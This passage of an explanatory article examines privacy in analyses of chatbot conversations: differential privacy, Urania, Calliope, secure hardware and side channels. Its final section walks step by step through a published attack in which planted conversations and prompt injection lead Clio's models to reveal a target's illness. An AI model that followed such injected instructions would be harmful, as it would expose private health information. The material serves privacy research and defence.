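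Sampling makes this far harder. Thoughtful Technologist notes that ChatGPT users were sending more than 18 billion messages a week by mid-2025. Even if Chatterji and colleagues had drawn all 1.58 million messages from a single week, each message would have had only about a one in 11,000 chance of selection. To expect 99 messages in the sample, the attacker would need to plant over a million, from a great many accounts. The actual number would typically vary by about ten in either direction, so it would be exactly 99 only about 4% of the time. Each of Ruth's messages would also have only the same one in 11,000 chance of being in the sample.

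A company would lose this protection if it labelled every message, as it might to look for abuse, or if it published many small categories from a large sample. The attack also becomes easier if the attacker can see exact counts, because they can plant more than 99 accounts and subtract their own messages from the count, provided they know how many of those messages the company included.

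## Adding differential privacy

Publishing a row only when it covers at least 100 users can still reveal to an attacker whether a particular person is in the group. If the group has 99 other users, the row appears only if Ruth Calloway is also in it. Differential privacy (DP) makes her presence harder to infer by adding random noise before the company publishes anything. A number called epsilon limits how much the presence of one record can change the result.

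### The definition

The definition dates from 2006 and concerns randomised procedures that turn a dataset into an output. Two datasets are adjacent if adding or removing one record turns one into the other. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every adjacent pair x and x′ and every set of possible outputs E:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here E could be any outcome Ruth might worry about, such as a report that mentions bookkeepers with Parkinson's disease. Including her conversation can multiply the probability of that outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ for rare failures. Researchers often set δ at around one in a million. The two datasets can swap places in the formula, so the same limit applies to leaving her conversation out.

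The inequality has to hold for every pair of adjacent datasets, so it holds even if an attacker wrote every other conversation in the data, and no matter what the attacker already knows about Ruth. *Statistical anonymity* (2022) contrasts this with k-anonymity, whose protection depends on what other information an attacker can find.

DP still lets readers learn about people in general, because one record hardly affects such findings.

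### Hiding one person in a count

The simplest private procedure adds noise from the Laplace distribution to a count. With scale 1/ε, the probability density of an error x is (ε/2)e^(−ε|x|), so small errors are more likely than large ones. Adding one user shifts the curve by one, which changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε. The noisy count therefore satisfies the definition with δ = 0. At ε = 1, errors average 1 in size and 95% are smaller than 3, which hardly matters for a count in the thousands.

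In the earlier example, an attacker sends messages from 99 accounts so that Ruth would be the hundredth user in a category. Suppose the company now adds noise to the count and publishes the row only if the noisy count is at least 100. If Ruth is in the category, the true count is 100 and the row appears half the time. If she isn't, the true count is 99 and the row appears only if the noise is at least 1, which has probability ½e^(−ε). The last column of the table assumes that the attacker initially considered both cases equally likely.

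| ε | e^ε | Row appears if Ruth is in the category | Row appears if she isn't | Attacker's confidence that she is, after seeing the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 50% | 45% | 53% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 50% | 18% | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 50% | 0.3% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,000 | 50% | 0.002% | 99.995% |
| 25 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 50% | 1 in 140 billion | Almost total |

At ε = 1, the attacker learns something, but Ruth can still plausibly deny it. At ε = 25, the noise scale is 0.04 of a person, so the row reveals her almost as reliably as it would without noise. Because ε is an exponent, the privacy guarantee at ε = 25 is billions of times weaker than at ε = 1.

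Noise also protects against subtracting one report's counts from another's. In the earlier example of two overlapping reports, the difference between counts of 24 and 23 exposed one bookkeeper. If each count gets separate noise of scale 1, their difference has a standard deviation of 2, which hides a true difference of 1.

Publishing both counts weakens the privacy guarantee more than publishing one. The epsilons of successive analyses of the same data add up, so the two reports together have an epsilon of 2, and 52 weekly reports on the same records would reach 52. Researchers call the total a privacy budget. The epsilons don't add up when each analysis uses a separate group of records, because each record then affects only one analysis.

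### The difficulty with text

Tamkin and colleagues did not use differential privacy because it is hard to apply to written descriptions. A program can add random noise, such as 1.3, to a count, but there is no obvious equivalent for a sentence.

The deeper problem is limiting how much one conversation can change the output. *PIMENTO* (2026), which proposes a privacy framework for querying text, points out that DP needs a well-defined notion of an individual's contribution. One user changes a count by exactly 1. But if Clio's larger model reads 50 summaries, including Ruth's, hers could leave the description unchanged, add a word to it or alter it completely. Nobody can calculate the maximum effect in advance, so nobody knows how much noise would be enough.

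Even if the model that writes the descriptions never sees the raw conversations, its prompt contains clusters, labels and keywords that depend on individual records, as Razeghi (2026) notes in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*. Each of these needs its own protection.

### How Urania works

Google's researchers avoided the problem by adding noise to numbers before having a model write text. Their system, Urania, broadly resembles Clio but protects each step that combines conversations.

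1. A model summarises each conversation in up to 20 words, and an embedding model turns the summary into a list of numbers. Each result depends on one conversation only, and nobody outside the pipeline receives it, so this step needs no noise.
2. A private version of k-means finds the cluster centres. In ordinary k-means, one unusual conversation can pull a centre towards itself, so the private version adds noise to limit this. It releases only the centres, because a list of which conversation belongs to which cluster would reveal individual records.
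3. The program assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, counts the conversations in each cluster and adds noise to the counts. It skips any cluster whose noisy count is below a threshold.
4. For a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five relevant keywords from a list of about 200. The program counts how often each keyword occurs in the cluster, adds noise and keeps the most frequent ones.
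5. Another model writes a name and a two-sentence description from those keywords alone.

Limiting each conversation to five keywords limits its influence. Ruth's conversation can change at most five keyword counts by 1 each, whatever it contains, so noise of scale 5/ε is enough. Because every conversation belongs to only one cluster, the program can count keywords in thousands of clusters with the same privacy loss as in one.

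Noise can push an empty cluster over the threshold in step 3. Urania then gives that cluster random keywords, and the model describes a topic that nobody discussed.

By the addition rule, the total epsilon is the sum of the epsilons for clustering, cluster sizes and keyword counts. The proof does not assume that the models follow privacy instructions. The prompt for step 1 even asks for important names and organisations, which would be unsafe in Clio.

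### Choosing the keywords

The list of 200 keywords needs protection too. If the model could choose any words, "Pellam" might end up on the list because of one conversation. *Urania* compares four ways of making the list.

- TF-IDF is an old formula that favours words that are frequent in one conversation but rare across the collection. The program adds noise to its count of how many conversations contain each word, then uses the formula to pick three to five words per conversation. This suits companies that don't want a language model to read the conversations at this stage.
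- A language model can pick the three to five words instead.
- A model can build the list entirely from public conversations. The researchers used WildChat, which costs no privacy but may miss topics that are new or specific to the company's users.
- A hybrid starts from the public list and adds words from private conversations where necessary.

When words come from private conversations, a procedure called partition selection determines which ones may appear. It counts the conversations that contributed each word, adds noise to the count, and keeps the word only if the noisy count exceeds a threshold. A model then reduces the remaining words, sometimes several thousand, to about 200.

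The privacy settings determine the threshold. If ε is 1, δ is one in a million and each conversation contributes up to five words, the formula in *Urania* gives a threshold of 66. A word from 67 conversations has a slightly better than even chance of passing, and a word that only Ruth used has a chance of about one in five million. The threshold would be 541 at ε = 0.1 and 8 at ε = 10.

In this pipeline, the minimum group size follows from a stated level of protection, whereas in other pipelines it is a judgement call. The noise makes the minimum hard to exploit with planted conversations.

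### Why the written summary costs nothing

The last step adds nothing to epsilon because of a property called post-processing. Anything computed from a private output, without going back to the data, is just as private as that output. The summarising model can infer no more about Ruth from the published keywords than a reader could, and the guarantee already covers every possible reader.

This also protects against much of the danger from planted conversations. In Clio, an attacker can hide instructions in a conversation that may reach the model that writes the descriptions. In Urania, that model receives only keywords from an approved list. Hidden instructions might still influence which five keywords an earlier model picks for that conversation, but the proof holds even for the worst possible choice.

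Differential privacy limits the effect of any one conversation, so a secret that 200 colleagues all paste into the chatbot could still appear on a list made from private conversations. If epsilon is large enough, a detail from a single conversation can appear too. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, therefore overstate the guarantee when they say it makes it impossible for the model to reveal sensitive data.

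Post-processing doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Razeghi points out that a model could mention a concept that isn't in the private output, or reverse a comparison between two numbers, without breaking the privacy guarantee. Razeghi's system, DP-SPIN, therefore runs each draft through a program that checks its topics, figures and rankings against the noisy data. If every draft fails, the system uses a fixed template.

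### What the noise costs

The Google team tested Urania on LMSYS-1M-Chat, a public dataset of a million chatbot conversations, using Gemini 2.0 Flash. They compared it with Simple-Clio, their simplified imitation of Clio. Simple-Clio's clusters averaged about 150 conversations. The team treated Simple-Clio's output as the right answer and measured what share of its topics also appeared in Urania's.

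The total epsilons in this table include 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for making the keyword list.

| Setting, as the paper labels it | ε for clustering | ε for keyword counts | Total ε | Topics kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | | | | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% |

Even the "high privacy" setting allows one conversation to make an outcome up to 148 times as likely, and it loses 92% of the topics. The version without noise loses 9%, so the noise causes most of the loss, rather than the use of keywords to describe clusters.

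*Urania* attributes the loss of topic coverage mainly to the private clustering. As epsilon falls, the algorithm finds fewer useful centres, and some are so far from the data that no conversation is assigned to them. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strongest. Between the two weakest settings, it fell by only 11%, but topic coverage fell by 36%. The researchers suspect that the algorithm systematically drops certain kinds of conversation, though their evaluation can't identify which ones. Small topics seem most likely to be dropped, since noise of a given size matters more in a small group.

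The choice of keyword list helped a little. At the "low privacy" setting, the list chosen by a language model kept 59% of topics, the public list 51%, the TF-IDF list 46% and the hybrid list 45%. The public list seems like a good choice because it kept more topics than the TF-IDF list without using any of the privacy budget.

Some other measures look much better but are less informative. The average similarity in meaning between Urania's summaries and the baseline's stayed between 0.73 and 0.77, and was highest at the strongest privacy setting. This measure compares each Urania summary with the closest baseline summary, so it doesn't penalise missing topics, and three hundred bland summaries can all score well because there are thousands of baseline summaries to match them with.

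A language model judge also chose Urania's summary over the baseline's in 62% to 70% of comparisons. Knop and Liu suggest that using frequent keywords makes the summaries more concise and focused. But when a model scored the summaries separately from 1 to 5, both systems averaged below 1.4, so the judge was choosing between two poor descriptions. In one example, a user asks whether the assistant speaks Russian. The baseline files the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania files it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". The researchers acknowledge that human judges might be less impressed by the broader labels.

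Larger datasets should reduce the loss. The noise in a count depends on epsilon, not on the number of conversations, so a topic with 10,000 conversations survives much more easily than one with 100. A company with hundreds of millions of conversations might keep most of its main topics at a much smaller epsilon, but the evaluation doesn't test this.

### Replacing the clustering

*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with Urania, removes private clustering, the source of most of the problems, and works with words throughout. A model writes a short summary and a few keywords for each document. Partition selection picks out the common keywords, and a model proposes topics based on them. A model then assigns each document to a topic, and the system repeats the process within each topic to find narrower ones.

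When epsilon is very small, few keywords survive and the topics become broader. If none survive, the model proposes topics from its general knowledge. Cohen and colleagues regard this gradual decline as an advantage over Urania, which produces something closer to a random grouping. But readers could mistake a plausible, entirely invented list of topics for a finding about users. The main safeguard is the noisy topic sizes, which should show that few documents fit an invented topic.

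Cohen and colleagues compared Urania and Calliope at ε = 0.1, 1 and 10 on six public datasets. At small values of ε, Urania could not produce a reasonable number of clusters or describe them well. Calliope did much better when a judge had to match a handful of documents to the right cluster description. The systems were about equal when the judge had to spot, without using the descriptions, which document came from a different cluster.

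The comparison slightly favored Urania, which could use the full stated epsilon twice, once for clustering and once for keywords, while Calliope had to divide it among all its steps. However, the datasets contained only short requests, bank queries, tweets, film reviews and news articles, which are mostly easier to classify than chatbot conversations.

Calliope also costs more to run because a model has to process every document again at each level of the hierarchy. On the largest dataset, which has a million short texts, it cost about $175, compared with $40 for Urania.

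DP-SPIN takes its list of concepts from public or separate data, which avoids the problem of finding topics. The list is fixed in advance, like the labels in OpenAI's classifier pipeline, and DP-SPIN adds noise to the total for each concept. A record can count towards several concepts, but its contributions can't add up to more than 1, so Laplace noise of scale 1/ε is enough. Because the list is fixed, the method can't reveal a use that nobody thought to include.

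### Detecting one conversation

The Google team also tried to measure the protection directly. They created 100 artificial conversations, one of them about a sensitive health matter, and ran each pipeline 200 times, including the sensitive conversation in half the runs. An attacker then tried to tell which runs had included it by checking how closely any published summary resembled it.

The attacker's score is its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen run with the conversation gets a higher resemblance score than a randomly chosen run without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The attacker scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the Clio-like baseline.

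The experiment is too small to support Knop and Liu's conclusion that Urania offers significantly stronger protection. With 100 runs of each kind, each score has a standard error of about 0.04, so a gap of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. The attack also barely worked on the system without formal protection. The sensitive conversation was an ordinary one, not designed to be easy to detect, and the researchers acknowledge that a more careful attack might do better.

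The test used a total ε of 21, and at that setting the guarantee allows a probability ratio of over a billion. A score near 0.5 therefore shows that this attack failed, but the guarantee gives little reason to expect that a better attack would also fail.

### A stronger attack

In 2026, Annamalai and colleagues tried a better one, running their planted-conversation attack to infer patients' diseases from a simplified version of Urania. The table gives the attack's precision, which is the share of correct answers among cases where the attacker was confident enough to name a disease.

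| Models running the system | Clio | Urania, ε = 50 | Urania, ε = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 100% | 65% | 48% |
| Qwen | 100% | 100% | 51% |
| Gemma | 100% | 71% | 15% |
| Llama | 100% | 58% | 35% |

Urania lowers the attacker's precision partly because its noise can put a disease into a description when nobody in the cluster has it, and the attacker can't tell these false diseases from real ones. An attacker who found a disease when attacking Clio could be sure of it, but would be wrong about half the time against Urania at ε = 25 with Claude models.

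That is a real improvement, but far from full protection. A random guess among the 47 diseases in the test would be right about 2% of the time, so an answer with 48% precision is still very revealing. With Qwen at ε = 50, the noise made no difference to precision.

Annamalai and colleagues simplified Urania in ways that probably helped the attacker. They described every cluster regardless of size, and their keyword list contained every possible disease, age and gender. They also joined the top keywords instead of having a model write a description. These changes don't affect the formal guarantee. However, the attack can't extract a word that isn't on the list, and a general list of 200 keywords would omit most of the diseases. For Urania, they report only the attack's precision, so the results don't show how many patients the attacker could expose.

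Both epsilons also give far weaker privacy guarantees than is normal in practice. Annamalai and colleagues acknowledge this and say they chose large values mainly for comparison with Clio's privacy auditor. *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, 2026) reports that a deployed Google system uses an epsilon of 1. The 2020 US census used an unusually high epsilon of 19.61, which is still lower than both. At ε = 50, the permitted ratio is about 5 × 10²¹, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

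The experiment did not test ε = 1, but the risk at that setting can be estimated mathematically. Changing a patient's disease is equivalent to removing one record and adding another, so it can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. Ignoring δ, an attacker who starts with a 2% chance of being right could then reach at most about 14% with any attack. At ε = 25, the same calculation gives a limit close to 100%.

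The attack is therefore consistent with Urania's proof. It shows that the strength of a formal guarantee depends on its epsilon, and that "differentially private" means little unless the company states that number. But Urania keeps most of its topics only at an epsilon of about 17, and it loses nearly all of them at the lowest epsilon in its evaluation, which is still above 1.

### One conversation or one user

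Urania's and Calliope's guarantees both cover the addition or removal of one conversation. Knop and Liu describe epsilon as a limit on any single user's contributions, but that is true only if each user has one conversation in the data.

Suppose someone has 50 conversations in the data, all about the same illness, and the company publishes a noisy count of conversations on that subject at ε = 1. The true count is 80 with this person and 30 without. The noise is usually smaller than 3, so a reader who knows roughly how many conversations everyone else had about the illness can tell whether the person is included. The person wants to hide the illness, but the guarantee only hides whether any single conversation took place.

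In general, removing 50 records one after another can multiply the probability of an outcome by e^ε each time, so the limit for the whole person is e^(50ε). At ε = 1, this is the same useless 5 × 10²¹ as before. The allowance δ grows even faster. To guarantee an epsilon of 1 for this person, the company would need an epsilon of 0.02 per conversation, which takes 50 times as much noise. For someone with 500 conversations, it would need 500 times as much. Razeghi likewise criticizes Urania's guarantee for setting no fixed limit per user, since a user with many conversations can affect the clustering and the statistics of many clusters at once.

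The heaviest users get the weakest protection, and they may well be the people who confide most in a chatbot. *Urania* lists user-level protection as an open problem.

The simplest remedy is to analyse only one conversation from each account, which makes the two guarantees the same as long as each person has one account. DP-SPIN does something less wasteful. It adds up everything a user contributes, and if the total exceeds a limit B, it scales all of it down to fit:

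Clip_B(z) = B × z / max(B, ‖z‖₁)

Here z is the list of the user's contributions to each concept and ‖z‖₁ is their sum. With B = 5, the person with 50 conversations about an illness adds 5 to its total instead of 50. Noise of scale B/ε, which is 5 at ε = 1, is then enough to hide any user, however many conversations they have.

A low limit B needs little noise but under-represents heavy users, so the results describe what typical users do rather than what most conversations are about. Raising B represents heavy users better but requires more noise for everyone.

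Clipping also requires a way to tell which records belong to the same person. Razeghi could test per-user protection on Amazon and Yelp reviews but not on complaints to a US consumer agency, because the complaint records had no stable user identifier. OpenAI's pipeline removes account identifiers at the start, so to use clipping it would have to keep at least a pseudonym for each account until the counting was finished.

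Repeated studies cause a similar problem. Someone who uses a chatbot all year may be in every monthly report, and twelve reports with a per-user epsilon of 1 add up to an epsilon of 12. Cohen and colleagues say it remains an open challenge to update the topics as new conversations arrive without exhausting the privacy budget.

Google's engineers have considered using Urania outside the laboratory. Pravilov's June 2026 talk, *A DP Framework for Gaining Insights into AI Chatbot Use*, covered its practical applications and operational challenges. But Google's ATLAS study, published that year, relies on filters and a minimum cluster size instead. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) introduced the system with an epsilon of 1, which runs inside secure hardware. That system has an easier task, since it sorts transcripts from Google's Pixel Recorder app into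 categories and publishes noisy counts without written descriptions. Its guarantee covers whole users.

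## Restricting who and what can reach the raw conversations

Differential privacy limits what readers can learn from a published result, but it doesn't stop an employee from opening the conversations used to produce it. Anthropic has internal rules about who may open them. Google has built a system that uses hardware to prevent its own staff from seeing the conversations, and outsiders can check much of how it works.

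### Clio's access rules

Clio processes conversations in a private environment that only a small number of authorised staff can enter. Everyone else at Anthropic sees only the aggregated results. Tamkin and colleagues also describe a "traces" feature, which displays representative conversations from a cluster. Anyone using Clio on public or synthetic data can use this feature, but for Claude conversations it is limited to employees with an authorised business need, such as the trust and safety team. Clio can therefore link a cluster back to its conversations, but ordinary analysts don't have permission to follow the link.

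Published research excludes business customers (those on Team and Enterprise plans and developers who use the API). In the 2026 pilot for outside researchers, Anthropic included conversations with Claude Code, its programming tool, only from consumers who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models. Anthropic mentions no such condition for the roughly 500,000 ordinary Claude conversations in the pilot, so Ruth Calloway's conversations could have been among them.

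### The safety exception

Anthropic uses a different version of Clio to look for abuse. This version switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the privacy auditor, so a cluster may describe a single person, and staff can link the results to accounts. It also covers some API traffic. Its results reveal much more, and fewer people are allowed to see them.

Anthropic needs the link because it can't ban an account without identifying it. When a cluster looks suspicious, designated members of the trust and safety team may read conversations flagged as possible violations. They found the network of spam accounts this way, along with accounts that all used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play and others that were reselling access to Claude.

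The exception also reaches people who have done nothing wrong. Before the 2024 US elections, a model selected conversations related to US politics, "even if only loosely", and Clio grouped them for the safety team. Many of these conversations were harmless, such as questions about how the political system works. Some clusters led to further runs, limited human review and account removals.

Tamkin and colleagues also found that Anthropic's safety classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés and job applications, perhaps because these contain so much personal information. If so, the harmless conversations most likely to qualify for human reading included some that revealed the most about their users. Tamkin and colleagues don't say how many flagged conversations staff read. They say that Anthropic doesn't ban anyone automatically based on a cluster alone, which protects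 users from wrongful bans but may require a person to read their conversations.

Research and safety work are not completely separate. When a research run reveals violations, Anthropic's standard practice is to pass the grouped results to its safety team, according to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Those results don't identify anyone, but they could lead to a safety run that identifies users.

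Users probably can't opt out through their settings either. Anthropic promises in its data privacy FAQ not to use incognito chats to improve Claude, but says it may still use conversations flagged by its safety classifiers to detect harmful content and enforce its policies.

### What "no one reads them" covers

Anthropic says no one, including its employees, sees the underlying conversations when it uses Clio for research. People do read conversations for other purposes.

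| Activity | Who reads conversations |
|---|---|
| Research run by Anthropic | Nobody, as part of the run |
| Research run for outsiders | Nobody, and the outside researchers never have access |
| Checking Clio's accuracy | Reviewers, who read 200 conversations for the 2024 paper |
| Safety investigation | Designated staff, who may read flagged conversations |

Those 200 conversations came from real users of Claude's free and Pro plans. Reviewers saw them without metadata, which hid the accounts but not what the users typed. If 10% of the randomly chosen half contained private information, in line with the earlier estimate, the reviewers read about ten such conversations in that half alone.

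Reading 200 conversations to test a system that processes millions seems reasonable. But "no one reads them" accurately describes only how analysts do research with Clio. It doesn't mean that employees never read conversations or are unable to.

Outsiders also cannot check the access rules. The Imperial College researchers who attacked Clio's published clusters left Anthropic's internal use of Clio, its general handling of user data and the security of its servers out of their threat model. The rules depend on Anthropic enforcing them, and they offer little protection if someone steals an authorised employee's login.

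### Locking out the operator

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is hardware that runs a program in isolation and can prove to outsiders which program it runs. On an ordinary cloud server, whoever controls the hypervisor, the program that manages the virtual machines, can read their memory. In one widely used design, described in *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), the processor prevents this by encrypting each protected machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never has. The processor also detects tampering.

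The proof is called attestation. When the protected machine starts, its hardware computes and signs a fingerprint of the loaded software. Anyone can trace the signature back to AMD's certificates and compare the fingerprint with that of a published program. A phone can do this before it sends any data.

In principle, cryptography could let a model process the data without decrypting it, but running a generative model this way still takes a lot of computation, according to *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026). A model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) runs far more efficiently because it reads unencrypted text.

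### Provably Private Insights

Google's Provably Private Insights combines a trusted execution environment (TEE) with differential privacy. It builds on an earlier design, *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), which Google first used in its Gboard phone keyboard. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's steps.

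1. The phone gets an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs in a TEE. It checks that a public log lists the key service's software and the access policy for the data.
2. The phone encrypts the data and uploads it with the policy attached. The policy names the programs that may process the data and sets the value of epsilon.
3. The key service releases decryption keys only to those programs, and only when they run in TEEs.
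4. A language model answers a question about each upload, such as what its topic is. It reads one upload at a time, and the program resets it afterwards so that nothing carries over.
5. Another program counts the answers, limits how much each upload can contribute, adds noise and withholds rare answers. Only these totals leave the TEE.

Google could reduce the noise by repeating the analysis and averaging the results. To prevent this, the key service keeps a record of which data a program has used, and the policy can limit each upload to one result. Google can't reset the record without destroying the decryption keys.

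The key service erases old keys, which makes the data they protect unreadable, but it relies on Google's servers for the time. Cheu and colleagues therefore say outsiders can't verify whether the system meets its deletion deadlines.

The policy doesn't specify which question the model answers. An engineer could ask whether each transcript mentions a boatyard bookkeeper with Parkinson's, and the noise would still hide whether Ruth's did. Google can therefore change the question often without weakening the guarantee, but a user can't tell from the policy what the model will look for.

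### What Google has done with it

In the Recorder app, Google analyses only some of the transcripts from users who have turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, sorts them into topics, and the published chart of topics has an epsilon of 1.

In Tandon's example, a voice note contains a client's name, insurance policy number and home address. The note adds to the count for "Reminder", and nothing else about it leaves the TEE. A label such as "alien encounter" stays hidden because too few transcripts have it.

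The designers call the results helpful but don't say what Google learned about Recorder's users or changed as a result. The deployment is therefore better evidence that the method works in a real product than that it produces useful research.

The system also has limited capacity. In June 2026 it ran only on ordinary processors and handled up to about 100,000 inputs in a batch, so Google's ATLAS study of 14.7 million interactions would take about 147 batches. Tandon says speed and memory are significant obstacles to using models with more than 20 billion parameters.

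The guarantee may also be weaker than it sounds. Lagzdin and Ramage say it covers whole users, but Cheu and colleagues say the system treats each upload separately. Both can be right only if each phone uploads once per analysis. If a phone made seven uploads, the person's combined epsilon could reach 7 instead of 1. Google can prevent this by scheduling one upload per phone for each analysis, and may do so for Recorder. It plans to have the server group uploads by user, so the guarantee would no longer depend on the schedule.

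### What users still have to trust

Attestation shows that a particular program is running on a genuine chip, but not that the program is safe. Someone still has to inspect the code, which Google has published.

Cheu and colleagues give an example of how a subtle flaw could expose someone. Their system limits how many categories each upload may count towards, and it sets the limit at the 83rd percentile of the number of categories per upload. Suppose an attacker knows that Alice's upload falls either under "normal" alone or under both "normal" and "embarrassing". The attacker adds 82 uploads with one category and 17 with two. Alice's is now the 83rd of 100, so the limit is 2 if her upload falls under "embarrassing" and 1 if it doesn't. Google's program avoids this by calculating the percentile with differential privacy. A simpler program that calculated it exactly would have passed attestation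 just as easily, but would have revealed Alice's secret.

The public log has a similar limit. Google can't secretly give one user a weaker version, because phones accept only software and policies in the log. But it could publish a weaker policy for everyone, and phones would accept it. Outsiders could notice only if they watched the log and understood the change.

Users also have to trust the chip maker, whose signature supports the whole proof. Cheu and colleagues assume that the chip maker is independent of the company running the analysis and doesn't collude with it. This is reasonable while Google uses AMD processors. But Google also hopes to run larger models on TPUs, which it designs itself, and the assumption would then no longer hold.

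The proof covers only what happens to the data after upload. Before encryption, the transcript is readable on the phone, and Google makes both the Pixel and the Recorder app.

### Side channels

Even when a program's memory is encrypted, the operator may be able to observe how long the program takes or which parts of memory it uses. These clues, called side channels, can reveal information about the data. Cheu and colleagues state that their system doesn't yet protect against them.

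In *SNPeek*, Zhang, Cheu and colleagues (2025) tested this on code that Google had deployed in Gboard to find common new words. They ran it on AMD hardware with ten web addresses as input. Nine were copies of the same address, and the tenth was either another copy or an embarrassing address. The patterns of memory use differed visibly between the two cases. In a simplified version of the program, an attacker who controlled the server and all the other entries could tell two such cases apart every time.

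The published totals were differentially private, but differential privacy protects only what its definition counts as output, and this attacker could also observe the program as it ran. Zhang and colleagues tried adding a random number of dummy entries, which hid the difference in one stage of the program but not in another. The project teams they notified acknowledged the problem and said they were working on stronger protections. Intel, AMD and Arm all exclude these kinds of leak from the protections they promise, which leaves application developers to deal with them.

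Side channels can also expose the text that a language model reads. *OTRO* (2026) describes an attack called TDXRay on a model running in Intel's version of a TEE. The attack reconstructed users' prompts with over 90% similarity while the memory stayed encrypted. Recorder's analysis also has a model read private text, but it uses AMD chips, so this result doesn't show that the same attack would work there.

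Google's researchers expect more such discoveries. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) adds a layer of cryptography so that privacy no longer depends on the hardware alone. Phones encrypt the values they report so that the server can add them up without decrypting them, and only the noisy total is ever decrypted.

This works for sums, but it doesn't let a model on the server read a transcript, so the phone would have to choose the label itself and send it encrypted. Cheu and colleagues moved the labeling to a server because models small enough for a phone are less capable and can slow the phone down. For now, Google can either have a better model read the text or avoid relying on the hardware for secrecy, but not both.

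Even with these weaknesses, the hardware makes snooping much harder. An authorised Anthropic employee can open a conversation through Clio, while someone at Google would have to take control of a server and carry out a specialised attack to read a Recorder transcript.

### Fixed questions and open exploration

Provably Private Insights works best when analysts already know what they want to count. The model can generate its own labels, but the system releases a label only if many uploads share it. Many uploads can share a short label like "Reminder", but two-sentence summaries like Clio's would almost never match word for word, so the system would withhold nearly all of them.

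Finding themes among differently worded summaries requires comparing them, as Clio and Urania do. Google intends to run private clustering inside TEEs, but as of June 2026 this was still future work.

Analysts also can't easily correct a bad question. Researchers at Anthropic can't read the conversations to find out what went wrong, so they refine a question by running it repeatedly over several weeks. If Google's policy allows each upload to contribute to only one result, every new attempt needs new data.

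Google's system is even less suited to safety investigations. Investigators need to trace a suspicious pattern to an account, and the system is designed to make that impossible. A company that wants to use such a system and also run safety investigations has to keep a readable copy of the data somewhere else.

Chatbot companies usually already have that copy. Recorder's transcripts start on the user's phone, so Google can avoid holding them in readable form. Ruth's conversation reached Anthropic's servers when she asked for help, because Claude had to read it to reply. Analysing an encrypted copy in a TEE would not protect the original. A company could protect it by running the chatbot itself in a TEE, as Apple and Meta have done for some AI features. But its safety staff would then lose access to flagged conversations unless the company built in an exception.

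## Testing a pipeline with planted conversations

Access rules and secure hardware limit who can take conversations out of a pipeline, but they don't stop anyone with a chatbot account from adding them. In March 2026, Annamalai and colleagues published the first attack to exploit this in a system like Clio, and the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later accepted a revised version of their paper. The attacker holds dozens of conversations with the chatbot, hoping the pipeline will put them in the same cluster as one real person's conversation. If it does, the cluster's description may reveal that person's illness.

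### How the attack works

The attacker knows the target's age, gender and one symptom, as a colleague or relative easily might. The attacker also has a list of 47 diseases and knows that the target has one of them, but not which.

Annamalai and colleagues assume that the attacker can open several accounts and experiment with the models Clio uses, since these are publicly available. They also assume that the attacker knows the minimum cluster size, which they set at 50. Tamkin and colleagues don't publish the minimum Clio uses, but Annamalai and colleagues think an outsider could infer it, since Clio's larger model reads 50 summaries from each cluster and the smallest cluster in one published example has 51 conversations.

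Suppose Ruth Calloway's manager has noticed that her hand shakes and wants to know why.

1. He holds 49 conversations with Claude about a 58-year-old woman with a tremor. If Ruth has asked Claude about her own tremor, the summary of her conversation may be similar enough for k-means to put all 50 in one cluster.
2. Without Ruth's conversation, the cluster is one short of the minimum and Clio discards it. With hers, Clio keeps it and describes it.
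3. The manager's conversations also contain instructions to the models that run Clio, a technique called prompt injection. The instructions are meant to influence how the larger model describes the cluster.
4. He looks through the descriptions for a woman of Ruth's age with a tremor and a named disease. He never mentioned a disease himself, so it should have come from her conversation.

The second step uses planted conversations to defeat the minimum size, which is meant to protect the targeted person. In *Research highlight*, a post on a privacy consultant's blog, Ted calls the attack a clever new version of an old one, because researchers have known for decades that k-anonymity fails when an attacker can add records. Ted also points out that Anthropic's original privacy analysis missed the possibility of planted data.

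The manager also has to see the descriptions. If only employees can read them, he needs help from a curious employee. When the attack first appeared, usually only employees could read them, but since August 2026 anyone has been able to read the clusters from Anthropic's pilot.

He must also guess what Ruth asked. In the conversation described earlier, she wanted help with an email to her employer. The pipeline would probably group the summary of that conversation with others about difficult emails at work rather than with his 49 medical questions, so the attack would fail.

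### The experiment

Annamalai and colleagues attacked their own local rebuild of Anthropic's Clio. For each of 100 invented patients, they mixed the patient's chat and the planted conversations with 1,000 WildChat conversations, ran the pipeline, and tried to name the patient's disease. They used invented patients because they considered it unethical to attack real people's chats, and because WildChat's maintainers had already removed many of the sensitive ones.

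The researchers used the same four model families as in their test of the summaries. For the Claude version, they added Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the descriptions because the larger model in the original Clio was no longer available. They left the privacy auditor out of the main runs and tested it separately, where it flagged none of 163 successful attacks.

### Confident answers and guesses

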